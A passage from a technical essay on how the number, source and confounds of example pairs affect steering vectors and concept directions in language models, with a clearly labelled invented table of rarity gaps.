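In their experiment on dataset size, Bas and Novak multiplied each vector by coefficients from 1 to 10 before adding it, and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the answers expressed the behavior. They don't list all the sizes they used, but they discuss sets of 10 and of 100 or more, and they plot results for one behavior, a vegan persona. Vectors from small sets worked best at low coefficients. Vectors from larger sets kept improving as the coefficient rose, and answer quality collapsed only at higher coefficients.

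Bas and Novak conclude that ten examples are enough to capture the direction and that larger sets reduce noise. The additive model also predicts that larger sets reduce noise. In the running example, the mean difference vector from n pairs has an expected squared length of 1.25 + 25/n. The concept accounts for about 27% of this with ten pairs and 67% with 100. The vector from 100 pairs can therefore push the model further toward the concept before the unrelated part does too much damage.

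The vector also gets shorter as the noise averages out, from about 1.94 to 1.22 in this example. Bas and Novak found that the raw activation differences shrank as their sets grew. They don't mention rescaling the vectors to a common length, so some of the tolerance for higher coefficients may arise only because the same coefficient changed the activations less.

The calculation above includes a contamination of 0.5 at both sizes, and the vector still improves, so the experiment can't distinguish a clean vector from a contaminated one. Suppose the prompts for the vegan persona mention food and the neutral prompts don't. The vector would contain food as a topic, whatever the size of the set, and GPT-4.1 might well give higher vegan ratings to a model that keeps bringing up food. A simple check would be to replace the neutral prompts with prompts for an enthusiastic meat eater, so that both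 sides mention food.

Like Braun's analysis of convergence, the experiment varies the sample's size but not its source. If the larger sets came from the same ten prompts, they mostly added questions, and any peculiarity in the prompts' wording stayed in the average. Bas and Novak advise collecting more examples rather than looking for pairs that are as different as possible, which is reasonable advice for reducing noise. Across the 50 behaviors, they found no meaningful correlation between how far apart the two kinds of examples were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045), and a large separation could just as well come from a confound.

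The choice of examples can matter a lot even when their number is fixed. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compares vectors from sets of 128 training examples, selected by different scores. At one steering strength, the success rate ranged from 0.70 to 0.99. The selection may have changed the noise, the confounds or both. At a lower strength, the best selected set reached 0.59 and a random draw reached 0.60, so selecting by score wasn't clearly better than choosing at random.

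### What to report about a concept direction

To judge the noise in a direction, a reader needs the number of pairs and the variance V of the difference vectors. To judge the bias, the reader needs the gaps, listed by source. Here is an invented example for a male to female direction, with rarity gaps in halvings of word frequency:

| Source | Pairs | Mean rarity gap | Standard deviation of the gaps |
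|---|---|---|---|
| Job titles | 100 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Family and social roles | 100 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Animals | 100 | −0.3 | 2 |
| Chatbot | 100 | 0.8 | 2 |

The overall mean gap is 0.5, which is nearly five standard errors from zero if the 400 pairs are treated as independent. But the four source means differ far more than chance would explain, and a test based on those means puts the gap only 1.65 standard errors from zero, short of the 3.18 needed with four sources. If the model represents rarity, the direction computed from these 400 pairs contains the gap of 0.5 whichever test is used. It remains unclear whether new sources would have a similar gap on average, though a reader who saw only the pooled figures would think they would.

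The gaps also need to be converted into the units of the vectors, because on their own they show that the list is unbalanced but not how much this matters. If a regression on the gaps shows that one halving moves a difference vector by 0.4 times the length of the concept, a mean gap of 0.5 halvings gives a β of 0.2.

The last item is how well the sources agree, which can be measured by comparing the average dot product of difference vectors from the same source with the average for vectors from different sources. With τ at 0.5 and mean gaps that vary around zero, the first average is 1.25 and the second is 1.00. The difference, τ², includes every confound that varies between sources. It also includes real differences in the concept, since the step from "actor" to "actress" may not be the same as the step from "drake" to "duck". Park and colleagues state where their pairs came from, but most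 of their lists seem to have a single source, so this comparison isn't possible for those lists. Even where it is possible, sources can share a bias, as the two large vaccine surveys did, so readers still need the table of measured gaps.
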